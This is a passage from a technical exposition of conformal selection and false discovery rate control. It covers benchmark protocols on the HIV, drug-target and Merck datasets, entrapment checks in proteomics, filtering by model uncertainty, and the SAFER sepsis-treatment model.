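Random splitting makes the calibration cases and mock candidates exchangeable. A realised FDR clearly above the diagonal therefore suggests a mistake in the pipeline, such as including training cases in the calibration set. The plot cannot show how the procedure will perform on new candidates that differ from the old cases.

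Duplicates are harder to notice. If copies of a molecule are spread over all three sets, they affect calibration cases and mock candidates alike, so the FDR stays near the diagonal. But the power looks too high, because the model was trained on labelled copies of some mock candidates. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* avoids this in its solubility experiments by keeping each molecule in only one set.

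### Choices that change the measured values

Suppose four runs produce the following lists, and each mock pool contains 50 good cases.

| Run | Selected | False | FDP | Good cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 30% | 56% |

The mean FDP, which estimates the FDR, is 10%. Leaving out the empty lists would double it to 20% and double the measured power from 18.5% to 37%. The FDR guarantee covers only the average that includes empty lists, so a report should count their FDP and power as zero and state separately how many lists were empty.

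Pooling the errors across lists gives a third estimate, 13 false picks out of 50, or 26%. This estimates the selection-conditioned error rate, in which long lists count more and empty lists don't count. In conformal selection it tends to be higher than the FDR, because a calibration set with unusually few high-scoring bad cases makes the list longer and less accurate.

Another shortcut, keeping one calibration set and resampling only the mock pool, doesn't show whether the procedure controls the FDR. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, as Bates and colleagues stress. As a rough guide, if $B$ bad calibration cases score above the cut-off, the long-run error rate for that calibration set typically differs from the target by about $1/\sqrt{B+1}$ of the target. With a target of 10% and three such cases, long-run error rates of 5% and 15% are both unremarkable. Resampling the pool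 thousands of times would only measure one of these rates very precisely.

Keeping the model fixed is less of a problem because the guarantee holds for any model trained on separate data. If a model takes a lot of compute to train, a user can train it once and reshuffle only the calibration cases and mock candidates. The measured power then applies only to that model.

The report should also include the shortlists' lengths, since a realised FDR of 9% may come from lists of five candidates or five hundred. Zhu and Simeone's histograms of length, FDP and power over 100 trials show how often a list was too short to be useful.

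### The HIV experiment in full

Jin and Candès followed this protocol with the 41,127 molecules of the HIV dataset, split 6:2:2 into training, calibration and test sets. They described each molecule by the small chemical substructures it contains and trained the neural network for only three passes through the data, so the experiment would run on ordinary processors. The table adds the other two methods to the earlier results for the clipped score. Each cell lists averages over 100 random splits for target levels of 10%, 20% and 50%, in that order.

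| Method | Realised FDR | Power | Shortlist length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped score | 9.6%, 19.6%, 49.5% | 7.9%, 17.4%, 41.0% | 26.5, 64.2, 240 |
| Residual score | 9.9%, 19.6%, 49.4% | 7.7%, 17.4%, 41.0% | 25.8, 64.4, 239 |
| Bad calibration cases only | 8.6%, 19.2%, 47.4% | 7.4%, 16.9%, 39.7% | 24.8, 61.8, 222 |

The three columns provide a check on each other. Multiplying the list length by one minus the FDR gives the approximate number of true discoveries, and dividing that by the power gives the number of good candidates in the pool. For the clipped score, this gives 304, 297 and 296 active molecules. These agree well and put the active share at about 3.6%, slightly above the rounded 3% that Jin and Candès report for the training data.

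Although the power was only 7.9%, a list of 26 or 27 molecules contained about 24 active ones. A random list of that length would have contained one. The procedure could not include the other 280 or so active molecules at this target level because their scores were too similar to those of inactive ones.

The clipped and residual scores gave almost the same results. This is expected for a 0-or-1 outcome when the outcome cut-off is set to 0, because good calibration cases then never count against a candidate under either score. Setting it to 0.5 would define the same molecules as active but make the residual p-values larger. Calibrating on bad cases alone limits the FDR to $\alpha$ times the null share, here about 9.6%, 19.3% and 48.2%. It is therefore only slightly conservative when nearly all molecules are inactive.

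### How much noise to expect

Suppose a shortlist has 26 picks and each is independently bad with a probability of 10%. The standard deviation of its FDP is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{26}} \approx 0.059.$$

The average over 100 runs then has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Single lists vary far more. Under the same assumption, 49% of lists have an FDP above 10%, and 11% have at least five bad picks, which is an FDP of 19% or more. About 6% have no bad picks.

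Real shortlists vary more than this because the calibration set changes too. In the HIV experiment, a list of 26 qualifies at the 10% level only if at most one or two inactive calibration molecules outscore its last member, so adding or removing one such molecule can move the cut-off a long way. When the calibration set is as large as the pool, its variation roughly doubles the variance, so the standard deviation is closer to 0.08 and the standard error over 100 runs is closer to 0.008. Calculating both from the recorded FDPs is more reliable than using the formula.

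By this estimate, the realised FDRs for the clipped score are all within about one standard error of their targets. But the experiment could not have detected a small excess. An 80% chance of detecting a true FDR of 11% at a target of 10%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, would require about 210 runs if the standard deviation is 0.059 and about 430 if it is 0.083.

### Recruitment and drug-target data

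The recruitment dataset is much smaller. Of its 215 applicants, Jin and Candès used 86 for training, 86 for calibration and 43 as candidates. Over 100 splits, the mean FDP was within the target at 10%, 20% and 50% for all three methods. The FDP varied most when they calibrated only on applicants who had not received an offer, because there were so few of them. If fewer than half of the applicants were unqualified, the procedure selects everyone at the 50% level, so the near-perfect power of the residual and clipped scores at that level is little evidence of the model's quality.

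In the drug-target dataset, Jin and Candès used 20% of the pairs for training, 20% for calibration and 60% as candidates, to imitate a company that has tested only a small part of its library. They combined three outcome cut-offs, three target levels and two scores into 18 settings, and ran each 100 times. The FDR was very close to the target with the clipped score but much lower with the residual score, which also had much lower power. Under the residual score, many good pairs counted against the candidates, unlike in the HIV data. At the 10% level, the FDP varied noticeably between runs, more so with the residual score.

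Song and colleagues reran the drug-target experiment to test their upper bounds on the FDP, which should hold at every p-value limit at once with a probability of at least 90%. A run therefore counts as a success only if the bounds hold at every limit, which happened in 92 of 100 runs. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with the 90% guarantee.

They also simulated an analyst who starts at a target level of 5% and raises it in steps of five percentage points until the list contains at least 5% of the pool. The final target level tended to be lower than the FDP, while the bound stayed above it. A user who plans to adjust $\alpha$ in this way should include the adjustment in every test run, because a plot of results at fixed levels would not show the error.

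### Screening compounds on 15 datasets

Bai and colleagues tested conformal selection on 15 datasets that the drug company Merck released for a 2012 prediction contest. Each dataset contains between 1,569 and 37,388 compounds. They treated compounds with low values as desirable, as chemists do when they want to avoid molecules that act on the wrong protein. The share of desirable compounds ranges from 6% to 57% across the datasets. In each of 100 runs, they trained a random forest on 50% of the data, calibrated the clipped score on 35% and selected from the remaining 15%. The target levels ran from 10% to 50% in steps of five percentage points.

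Bai and colleagues compared conformal selection with an earlier method, eCounterscreen. eCounterscreen divides the distance between a compound's predicted activity and the cut-off by an estimate of the prediction error, then uses labelled data to find the limit on this ratio that seems to give the desired error rate. With all the data, conformal selection kept the realised FDR within the target on every dataset, while eCounterscreen's sometimes exceeded it. The difference was larger when both methods had only a random tenth of each dataset, especially at low target levels. Bai and colleagues explain that eCounterscreen estimates its limit from past data without correcting for the uncertainty of that estimate.

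Conformal selection had similar power to eCounterscreen on most datasets and clearly higher power on some. It was also faster, taking 39 seconds on the largest dataset, compared with 71 seconds for one version of eCounterscreen and about 22 hours for the other. Bai and colleagues also found that once the prediction model reached a certain accuracy, improving it further sometimes added very little power.

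For the smallest samples, a plot of realised FDR alone would make a procedure look successful even if it usually selected nothing. A tenth of the HIV protease dataset is about 321 compounds, which gives 112 for calibration and 48 candidates, about three of them desirable. Without random tie-breaking, a non-empty list at the 10% level must have at least five compounds, so with three desirable candidates, at least 40% of the list would be false. The average false proportion can then stay below 10% only if most lists are empty.

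### Auditing real shortlists

A laboratory can check the procedure on real candidates by testing the selected molecules. In *TxConformal*, Jin, Huang and colleagues did this in a search for new antibiotics with a fixed testing budget. They report that the predicted number of false positives closely matched the experimental results. This is stronger evidence than a test on old data, because nobody knew the outcomes when the molecules were selected.

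If the laboratory tests every selected molecule, it knows the FDP of that list exactly. It needs a statistical test only to judge whether the underlying error rate is too high. To distinguish an error rate $p_1$ from a target $p_0$, the number of selected cases it must label is approximately

$$\frac{\left(z_{0.95}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{0.80}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2},$$

where $z_{0.95} = 1.645$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.842$. These values give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the problem. For a target of 10%, the formula gives the following sizes.

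| True error rate | Selected cases to label |
|---|---|
| 12% | about 1,470 |
| 15% | about 250 |
| 20% | about 70 |

In an audit of 250 cases, the alarm would go off at about 33 false picks. If the shortlists were as short as those in the HIV experiment, it would take nine or ten of them to reach 250 cases. If they all used the same calibration set, the audit would measure the error rate for that set, which may differ from the FDR even if the procedure works correctly. That rate is more useful than the FDR to a laboratory that will keep using the same set.

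If the list is too long to label in full, auditors should label a random sample. Checking only the top would underestimate the error rate, because most false picks are near the score cut-off.

To measure power, the laboratory would have to test some rejected candidates as well as the selected ones, because power also depends on how many good candidates the procedure missed. In the HIV data at the 10% target level, about 3.4% of the rejected molecules were active. A random sample of 1,000 rejected molecules would contain about 34 active ones, give or take six, and would give an estimate of power between roughly 7% and 10%. The extra tests would cost far more than testing the shortlist.

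### Planting known-false candidates

Sometimes nobody can determine which discoveries are true. In proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, a mass spectrometer breaks protein fragments, or peptides, into smaller pieces and records their masses. Software then looks for the best match in a database of known peptides. There is usually no independent record of what the sample contained, so researchers test the software by entrapment. They add peptides to the database that cannot be in the sample, taken from an unrelated species or made by shuffling real sequences, without labelling them as additions. Any added peptide that the software reports is a false discovery.

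Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, examined how to turn the number of planted discoveries into an estimate of the FDP. Let $N_E$ be the number of planted peptides reported, $N_T$ the number of original ones reported, and $r$ the ratio of planted to original peptides in the database. The simplest estimate is

$$\frac{N_E}{N_T + N_E}.$$

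This is only a lower bound, because some of the original peptides that the software reports are also false. If a false match is equally likely to land on any peptide, each planted discovery implies about $1/r$ false discoveries among the original ones. The combined estimate adds these,

$$\frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E},$$

and is on average too high, so it serves as an upper bound. If the software reports 10,000 peptides, 100 of them planted, and $r = 1$, the FDP is probably between 1% and 2%.

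A lower bound above the software's stated FDR is evidence that control has failed, and an upper bound below it is evidence that control works. If the stated FDR lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive. Wen and colleagues found that many studies had used the lower bound as evidence that control works, or had used a formula that gives neither a valid upper bound nor a valid lower bound. Only three of the 17 published analyses they reviewed supported their claims of FDR control with a suitable estimate.

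They also propose a tighter upper bound, which pairs every original peptide with its own planted, shuffled version. If the original is absent from the sample, either member of the pair is equally likely to score higher. Each planted peptide reported without its partner therefore implies one false original reported without its planted partner. If the software reports both and the planted peptide scores higher, the pair counts as two false originals, one in that pair and one in a mirror-image pair where the original scored higher. If it reports both and the original scores higher, only the planted peptide counts as false, because the original may well be real.

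Wen and colleagues checked the estimates on a known mixture of 18 proteins, adding a much larger set of castor-bean peptides to the original database. Nearly every match to a castor-bean peptide had to be false, so they could count errors directly. Both upper bounds agreed closely with that count.

They then tested three programs for data-independent acquisition, in which the instrument fragments many peptides at once. A precursor is a peptide with a particular electric charge. The table shows how many datasets received each verdict.

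| Program | Discoveries | Controlled | Inconclusive | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | precursors | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| DIA-NN | proteins | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Spectronaut | precursors | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Spectronaut | proteins | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | peptides | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| EncyclopeDIA | proteins | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At a stated FDR of 1%, the highest estimated FDP was for EncyclopeDIA's proteins in one human dataset, at between 6.7% and 9.1%. The other two programs had their highest estimates for precursors in single-cell data, at between 2.3% and 4.7% for DIA-NN and between 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. DIA-NN reported up to 48% more discoveries on the single-cell dataset than it would have at an estimated FDP of 1%. A program that exceeds its stated FDR can therefore look more powerful than a competitor that keeps to it. Four established programs for an older technique, in which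 the instrument selects individual peptides to fragment, generally appeared to control the FDR.

One objection is that search programs often set their own cut-offs with shuffled peptides, so testing them with more shuffled peptides is circular. Wen and colleagues accept part of this criticism, but point out that the lower bound, on which most of their negative verdicts rely, requires only that the planted peptides be absent from the sample. The objection is more serious for positive verdicts, which also require planted peptides to attract false matches at least as often as original peptides that are absent from the sample do.

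A laboratory could test a model's shortlist in the same way by adding known inactive molecules to the pool. Suppose it adds 500 to a pool of 1,000, and a shortlist of 60 contains four of them. The lower bound is 4/60, or 7%, and the combined estimate, which is the upper bound, is 12/60, or 20%. The added molecules must be absent from both the model's training data and the calibration set, and at least as likely to be shortlisted as the unknown inactive ones. If they are obviously inactive, the model will reject them all and the upper bound will be far too low.

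A filter before the final selection can cause the same problem. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) studies searches that first narrow the database to the proteins that seem to be present. This step can remove a larger share of the planted sequences than of the original sequences that are also absent. Too few planted sequences then remain to represent the false discoveries, so the usual estimates are no longer valid.

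## Filtering by model uncertainty before, during and after selection

Many users also discard candidates whose predictions seem unreliable. Whether the FDR guarantee still holds depends on when they apply this filter and to which cases.

### What an uncertainty score measures

An uncertainty score is any number computed from the model that should be high when its prediction is unreliable. One cause of unreliability is noise in the outcome, as when repeated measurements of the same molecule give different binding strengths, and more training data would not remove it. Another cause is a lack of relevant training data, for example when a molecule is unlike any in the training set. Adding relevant data could reduce this second kind of uncertainty. A common measure of it is ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions from several models trained with different random starting values or training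 samples. The spread is small whenever the predictions are similar, even if they are all wrong.

People filter on uncertainty scores to avoid acting on predictions the model is unsure about. Jin and Ren mention a diagnostic scheme that refers a patient to a human when the prediction set is too large. Jin and Candès describe a practice in drug discovery of picking molecules with a high predicted value and a relatively short prediction interval. They call this a heuristic because it doesn't control the error rate of the resulting list.

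### The same fixed filter for calibration cases and candidates

A filter preserves FDR control if the user fixes the uncertainty score and its cut-off in advance and applies them to both calibration cases and candidates. The retained cases in both groups come from the same filtered population, so they are still exchangeable, and the cfBH proof applies with $n$ and $m$ recounted after the filter. Discarded candidates can't reach the shortlist, so controlling the FDR among the retained candidates also controls it for the whole procedure.

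In the earlier ten-candidate example, suppose the model's scores are probabilities and the filter retains only scores of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. Five candidates remain, with scores of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.08. Five of the twelve bad calibration cases also remain. If four of the seven good ones do too, the new counts are $n = 9$ and $m = 5$. The top four candidates still outscore every bad calibration case, so the estimated FDP of a list of four is

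$$\frac{5 \times 1}{10 \times 4} = 12.5\%,$$

exactly as before the filter. At a target level of 10%, the shortlist is still empty.

*Conformalized Multiple Testing after Data-dependent Selection* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) tested a fixed filter on health survey data. The researchers kept people with a body mass index above 30 and looked for those with diabetes, with a target FDR of 20%. Over 500 repetitions, the FDR was 20.0% when they filtered both groups and 23.9% when they filtered only the candidates. Body mass index is not an uncertainty score, but the guarantee doesn't depend on what the filter measures.

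### Filtering only the candidates

If the user leaves the calibration set unfiltered in the ten-candidate example, the top four candidates keep their p-values of 0.05. With $m = 5$, the estimated FDP of the list falls to $5 \times 0.05/4$, or 6.25%. The procedure therefore selects all four at a target level of 10%, even though the filter has provided no new evidence about them.

van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, write the change as a formula. If $\gamma$ is the retention, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value rises from $\alpha k/m$ to $\alpha k/(\gamma m)$. This is the limit that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule would use on the full pool at a target level of $\alpha/\gamma$. With a retention of 40% and a target of 10%, that level is 25%. If the filter retains every high-scoring candidate, the user therefore gets the same shortlist as an unfiltered run at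 25%. With the clipped score and large samples, the true FDR is also 25%, provided the null share is at least that high.

The inflated list can look like an improvement because power rises along with the error rate. In the HIV experiment, the unfiltered procedure selected about 26 molecules at a target level of 10% and 64 at 20%. Filtering out half of the candidates, all with low scores, would produce the list of 64 at a nominal level of 10%. Power would rise from 8% to 17%, and the error rate would also more than double.

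Filters do not always have this effect, because they may also remove high-scoring bad candidates. Let $r$ be the share of bad candidates above the score cut-off that pass the filter. With the clipped score and large samples, the procedure expects $\gamma m$ times the share of calibration cases that are bad and score above the cut-off. The actual number of false discoveries is $rm$ times that share. The true FDR is therefore about

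$$\alpha \cdot \frac{r}{\gamma}.$$

The table applies this to 40% retention and a 10% target level. The third column keeps the original $m$ in the Benjamini-Hochberg limits.

| High-scoring bad candidates that pass | FDR, candidates filtered, reduced m | FDR, candidates filtered, original m | FDR, both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

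The first row is realistic when the uncertainty score comes from the model's own probability. A candidate with a probability near 1 counts as certain by definition, so the filter never removes it.

Keeping the original $m$ restores the guarantee for any fixed filter based on the features. This is equivalent to giving every discarded candidate a p-value of 1, and each remaining candidate still contributes at most $\alpha/m$ to the FDR, as in the cfBH proof. However, it reduces power. The true FDR is about $\alpha r$, so a filter that removes many high-scoring bad candidates leaves most of the allowed error unused.

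Wang and colleagues compared similar options on four datasets, filtering on one feature in each, such as age in census data. They used 1,000 labelled cases and 2,000 candidates, and ranked the candidates against only the bad calibration cases. The correction in the middle column divides each p-value by the fraction of bad calibration cases that pass the filter, which is much like keeping the original $m$. Each cell gives the FDR and then the power, averaged over 100 runs at a target FDR of 10%.

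| Dataset | Candidates filtered | Candidates filtered, p-values corrected | Both groups filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 24.9%, 51.8% | 5.1%, 8.3% | 6.6%, 11.2% |
| Census income | 14.0%, 30.4% | 2.5%, 5.3% | 7.0%, 15.2% |
| Credit-card fraud | 12.7%, 86.7% | 3.5%, 84.9% | 8.9%, 85.9% |
| Staff promotion | 19.7%, 35.6% | 5.5%, 16.8% | 7.7%, 19.7% |

Wang and colleagues say these filters keep the cases below the 70th percentile. Keeping 70% of cases could raise the FDR only to about 14%, so the figures for abalone and promotion suggest that the filters kept fewer.

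Whether the error raises or lowers the FDR can also depend on the model. In one of their simulations, filtering only the candidates gave an FDR of 19.1% with a random forest but 7.9% with a small neural network. With the neural network, filtering both groups raised power from 64% to 89% and still kept the FDR at 9.7%.

The method's printed algorithm uses the original $m$ in the Benjamini-Hochberg limits, but the proof uses the number of retained candidates. Once the calibration set is filtered too, using the original $m$ only makes the limits stricter than necessary.

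### Independent filtering

Filtering only the tested hypotheses is standard practice in genetics, where it can be valid. In *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) studied 12,625 genes in 79 leukaemia patients, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. They removed the genes whose activity varied least across all patients, then tested whether each remaining gene's activity differed between patients with and without the mutation. This increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%.

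They require the filter to be independent of the test statistic when the null hypothesis is true. The p-values of the remaining true null hypotheses are then still uniform, so the reduced $m$ is correct. Some procedures, including Benjamini-Hochberg, also need the remaining p-values to have a suitable dependence structure. To increase power, the filter must also be related to the test statistic when there is a real effect. A gene that differs between the two groups tends to vary more overall, so the variance filter retains it. Reducing $m$ was not enough on its own, because Bourgon and colleagues lost about half of the discoveries when they removed half of the genes at random.

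A filter that ignores the group labels is not necessarily independent of the test. In an example from Bourgon and colleagues, an analyst clusters the patients into two groups by gene activity, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and then tests those genes for differences between the real groups. If many genes have strong effects, the clusters will match the real groups. The filter and the test are then the same calculation, and the analyst has formally tested only the most extreme results.

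van Iterson and colleagues compared filters in 1,000 simulated datasets in which 80% of genes had no real effect. A filter on the size of the difference between groups pushed the FDR further above its 5% target as it removed more genes. A variance filter and a filter on average signal did not, but the signal filter almost always reduced power.

For a model's shortlist, the corresponding condition is that the filter keeps the same share of bad candidates at every score. This condition applies to p-values calibrated only on bad cases. A filter based on the same model's uncertainty will rarely meet it, because a model's uncertainty usually varies with its prediction. A user can check in old data whether the filter keeps the same share of high-scoring and low-scoring bad cases, but filtering the calibration set as well is simpler.

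### Putting uncertainty into the score

Uncertainty can also be part of the score that ranks the candidates. cfBH works with any score fixed in advance, so a user could replace the model score $\hat\mu(x)$ with

$$\hat\mu(x) - \lambda\,u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the uncertainty score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, a molecule with a predicted binding strength of 8 and an ensemble spread of 2 gets a score of 6. It ranks below a molecule with a prediction of 7 and a spread of 0.5. *SAFER*, a model for recommending sepsis treatments, uses the uncertainty score alone for selection (*SAFER* (2025) ranks patients by it and then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg rule).

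A hard filter is a special case that gives the lowest possible score to everything above the uncertainty cut-off. This gives nearly the same result as filtering both groups beforehand. The only difference is that the FDP estimate uses the ratio $m/(n+1)$ from before the filter rather than after it, and the two ratios are close when the groups are large.

The user has to choose $\lambda$ or the cut-off without looking at the calibration outcomes. Trying several values and keeping the longest shortlist breaks the guarantee, just as it does with several models. Each value of $\lambda$ defines a different score, so the user can choose $\lambda$ validly with Bai and Jin's method for choosing models. Huo and colleagues also keep the choice valid, by building it into the score.

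### Filtering the finished shortlist

Suppose cfBH selects 100 candidates, 10 of them false, and the user then removes the 50 most uncertain. If all 50 are good, the 10 false discoveries remain and the FDP doubles from 10% to 20%. This can happen when ensemble disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. For example, the good candidates may be unusual molecules on which the models disagree, while the false ones share a misleading feature that leads every model to the same wrong prediction.

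Nair, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying conformal selections*, note that a subset of a list with a controlled FDR generally loses that control. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* shows that when candidates must meet several conditions, running a separate FDR-controlled selection for each condition and keeping the overlap can also push the FDR above the target. Filtering does preserve control of the family-wise error rate, because removing candidates from an error-free list cannot introduce an error.

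If the filter always keeps at least a fixed share $\rho$ of the shortlist, a crude remedy is to run the selection at a stricter level. Filtering cannot add false discoveries, so it multiplies the FDP by at most $1/\rho$. A user who will remove no more than half of the list can run cfBH at 5% and have an FDR of at most 10% after filtering.

Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, include the filter in the choice of the p-value limit. Their procedure, Focused BH, applies the filter to the list at every possible limit $t$ and estimates the FDP of what remains as

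$$\frac{m\,t}{\text{number of candidates left after the filter}}.$$

The procedure then takes the largest $t$ for which the estimated false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 candidates and $t = 0.01$, the expected number of false discoveries is at most 10. If 100 candidates meet that limit and 50 of them pass the filter, the estimate is 10/50, or 20%, which is above a target of 10%. At $t = 0.004$, the expected number is at most 4, so a filtered list of 40 would meet the target, with an estimate of 4/40.

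For positively dependent p-values, the proof requires that adding candidates to the list or lowering their p-values never reduces the number that pass the filter. A fixed uncertainty cut-off meets this condition, but a rule that keeps candidates with below-average uncertainty for their list does not. If four candidates have uncertainties of 4, 4, 4 and 7, the average is 4.75 and three pass. Adding a candidate with uncertainty 0 lowers the average to 3.8, so only the new candidate passes. Katsevich and colleagues also warn that the procedure can be conservative, since $mt$ still includes false discoveries that the filter removes.

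Nair and colleagues use e-values to let the user prune more freely. As in e-BH, every candidate on a list $R$ must have an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha|R|)$. With 1,000 candidates and a target level of 10%, this threshold is 100 for a list of 100 and 200 for a list of 50, so halving the list doubles the e-value required of each remaining candidate. The user may choose any list whose candidates all meet the threshold for its size. Nair and colleagues use the method to make shortlists more diverse, but it can optimise any other criterion, such as low total uncertainty.

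*ACS* (2025) describes an interactive version of conformal selection in which a scientist can change priorities after evaluating some candidates. The FDP bounds by Song and colleagues also apply to subsets of a list. If a bound allows at most 15 false discoveries in a list of 100, it allows at most 15 in any 50 of those candidates, or 30%.

### Cut-offs that depend on the data

Users often set the uncertainty cut-off from the current batch, for example by keeping the 400 least uncertain of 1,000 candidates. Because the candidates helped to set the cut-off and the calibration cases did not, applying the same cut-off to the calibration set may not be enough, depending on the rule.

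Wang and colleagues prove that the FDR guarantee holds when the filter keeps a fixed number or share of the candidates, such as the 400 least uncertain. Changing a retained candidate's uncertainty to any other value below the cut-off would not move the cut-off, so the candidate is still comparable with the calibration cases below the cut-off. Wang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds for a cut-off computed from candidates and calibration cases together, such as the 40th percentile of all uncertainty scores, because that calculation treats every case alike.

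When the cutoff is the candidates' average uncertainty, each candidate's own uncertainty shifts it. Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving each retained candidate its own calibration group, made up of the calibration cases with uncertainty below the average for all the *other* candidates. This makes each p-value valid, but the Benjamini-Hochberg proof no longer applies because the p-values come from different groups. An extra pruning step, similar to the one in OptCS, restores the false discovery rate guarantee.

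With large batches, the correction makes little difference. In two simulations with 1,200 candidates, the corrected method had FDRs of 9.86% and 9.80% at a target of 10%. An existing method whose proof does not cover this kind of filter had 9.85% and 9.80%.

Picking the cut-off that leaves the fewest high-scoring bad cases in the calibration set breaks the guarantee for the same reason that keeping the longest shortlist does. Setting the cut-off using training data avoids the problem.

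Sometimes the dependence is built into the uncertainty score itself. The length of a conformal prediction interval includes a margin computed from the calibration errors, so a filter that retains only short intervals depends on the calibration outcomes. Jin and Ren handle such filters by rebuilding a matching calibration group for each retained candidate:

1. Assume a value for the candidate's unknown outcome.
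2. Swap the candidate with one of the calibration cases and run the filter again on the swapped data.
3. Put that calibration case in the group if it passes the filter in the candidate's place.
4. Repeat for every calibration case, and use the resulting group to judge whether the assumed outcome is plausible.

Repeating this for every possible outcome gives a prediction set that contains the true outcome with the intended probability, given that the candidate passed the filter. The calculation is fast for interval lengths because a swap can move the margin only to the next larger or smaller calibration error.

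Recalibrating intervals after selection can greatly improve their coverage. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) predicted house prices and reported intervals only for selected houses. Their nominal 90% intervals contained the true price for only 61.5% of those houses. When they used only calibration houses that passed the same selection, coverage rose to 91.4%.

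However, both papers guarantee only coverage. Wang and colleagues needed separate proofs for FDR control, and these do not cover every filter. For example, they do not show whether the FDR is controlled when an algorithm clusters only the candidates and the user keeps one cluster.

### When filtering can increase power

With large samples, filtering doesn't help if the score already ranks candidates by their true probability of a good outcome, because by the Neyman-Pearson argument no other ranking has more power. Removing only candidates below the score cut-off leaves the shortlist unchanged, while removing candidates above it loses some of the best ones, and any replacements are less likely to have a good outcome.

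Filtering can help when the model ranks some candidates badly and the uncertainty score identifies which ones. Suppose 100 candidates share the model's top score. Sixty resemble the training data, and 57 of these are good. The other 40 are unfamiliar, and only 24 of these are good. The top group therefore has 19 bad candidates, so the procedure cannot select it at a target false discovery rate of 10%. If candidates with lower scores are worse still, the shortlist will usually be empty. Removing unfamiliar cases from both the calibration set and the pool leaves the 60 familiar candidates, of which only 5% are bad, so the procedure can now select them.

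A score that ranked the familiar candidates first and the unfamiliar ones next would do even better than the filter, because the list could also include about ten unfamiliar candidates, six of them good. The list would then have 70 candidates, seven of them bad, which is exactly the 10% allowed. The filter can't add these candidates because it has already excluded every unfamiliar one. An informative uncertainty score is therefore usually more useful as an input when training the final score than as a hard filter.

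To judge whether a filter helped, users should measure power against all good candidates in the original pool, including those the filter removed. Suppose the pool in this example has 120 good candidates and 70 of them pass the filter. The filtered shortlist contains 57 of them, so its power is 57/120, or 48%. Counting only the good candidates that passed would give 57/70, or 81%. Wang and colleagues measure power this second way, which is reasonable for a study of heavy smokers alone but not for a laboratory that wants to find active molecules anywhere in its library. Their power of 86% on the credit-card data does not count the frauds the filter removed.

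The share of good candidates that pass the filter is also an upper limit on power. If a filter removes 30% of the good candidates, power cannot exceed 70%, however well the later steps work. A test on old data can measure this share directly. The test should run the procedure with and without the filter, using the same random splits and target level, and compare how many good candidates each version finds.

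## A case in full: sepsis treatment recommendations selected by uncertainty

In the filters described so far, an uncertainty score helped select candidates, while a separate outcome, such as a molecule's activity, determined which selections were false. *SAFER*, by Shen, Ye, Xiong and Chen, uses uncertainty for both. Its model recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A selected patient counts as a false discovery if the model's uncertainty about that patient is too high.

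### Patients, treatments and splits

Shen and colleagues used two public collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III (2001–2012) and MIMIC-IV (2008–2019). In each, they followed sepsis patients from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after.

| Cohort | Survived | Died | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 3,118 | 427 | 12.0% |
| MIMIC-IV | 19,450 | 3,786 | 16.3% |

The model predicts how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, a patient will receive in the next four hours. Each has five dose levels (none and four increasingly high ranges), so there are 25 possible combinations, or treatment classes. One class accounts for 61.2% of the recorded treatments. The inputs are five demographic variables, 44 measurements taken over time, and the clinicians' notes.

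Shen and colleagues split the data by patient, with 80% of patients in the training set, 10% in the calibration set and 10% in the test set, so no patient appears in two sets. The calibration and test sets have about 355 patients each in MIMIC-III and 2,320 each in MIMIC-IV. The reported FDR is an average over 500 repetitions.

### The uncertainty score

A model that learns from medical records usually treats the clinicians' decisions as correct. Shen and colleagues argue that this assumption is doubtful for patients who died, because the treatment may have been right but insufficient, or may have contributed to the death. Discarding these patients' records would waste information, so the researchers look for a way to give them less weight.

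They first train a main module on all patients. It condenses each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and turns this into probabilities for the 25 treatments. They then train a second, smaller module on the same embeddings, but only for survivors. The uncertainty score $\kappa$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

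$$\kappa = \sum_{l=1}^{25} p_{\text{main}}(l)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{main}}(l)}{p_{\text{survivor}}(l)}.$$

The value of $\kappa$ is zero if the modules agree exactly. Suppose the main module gives three treatments probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the survivor module gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $\kappa$ is 0.09. If it instead gives the second treatment the highest probability, with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, then $\kappa$ is 0.63.

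Finally, they fine-tune the main module with a loss that gives less weight to patients with a high $\kappa$. This seems to improve the predictions. Without fine-tuning, the macro AUC, which averages how well the model separates each treatment from the others, fell from 0.87 to 0.71 on MIMIC-III and from 0.88 to 0.69 on MIMIC-IV.

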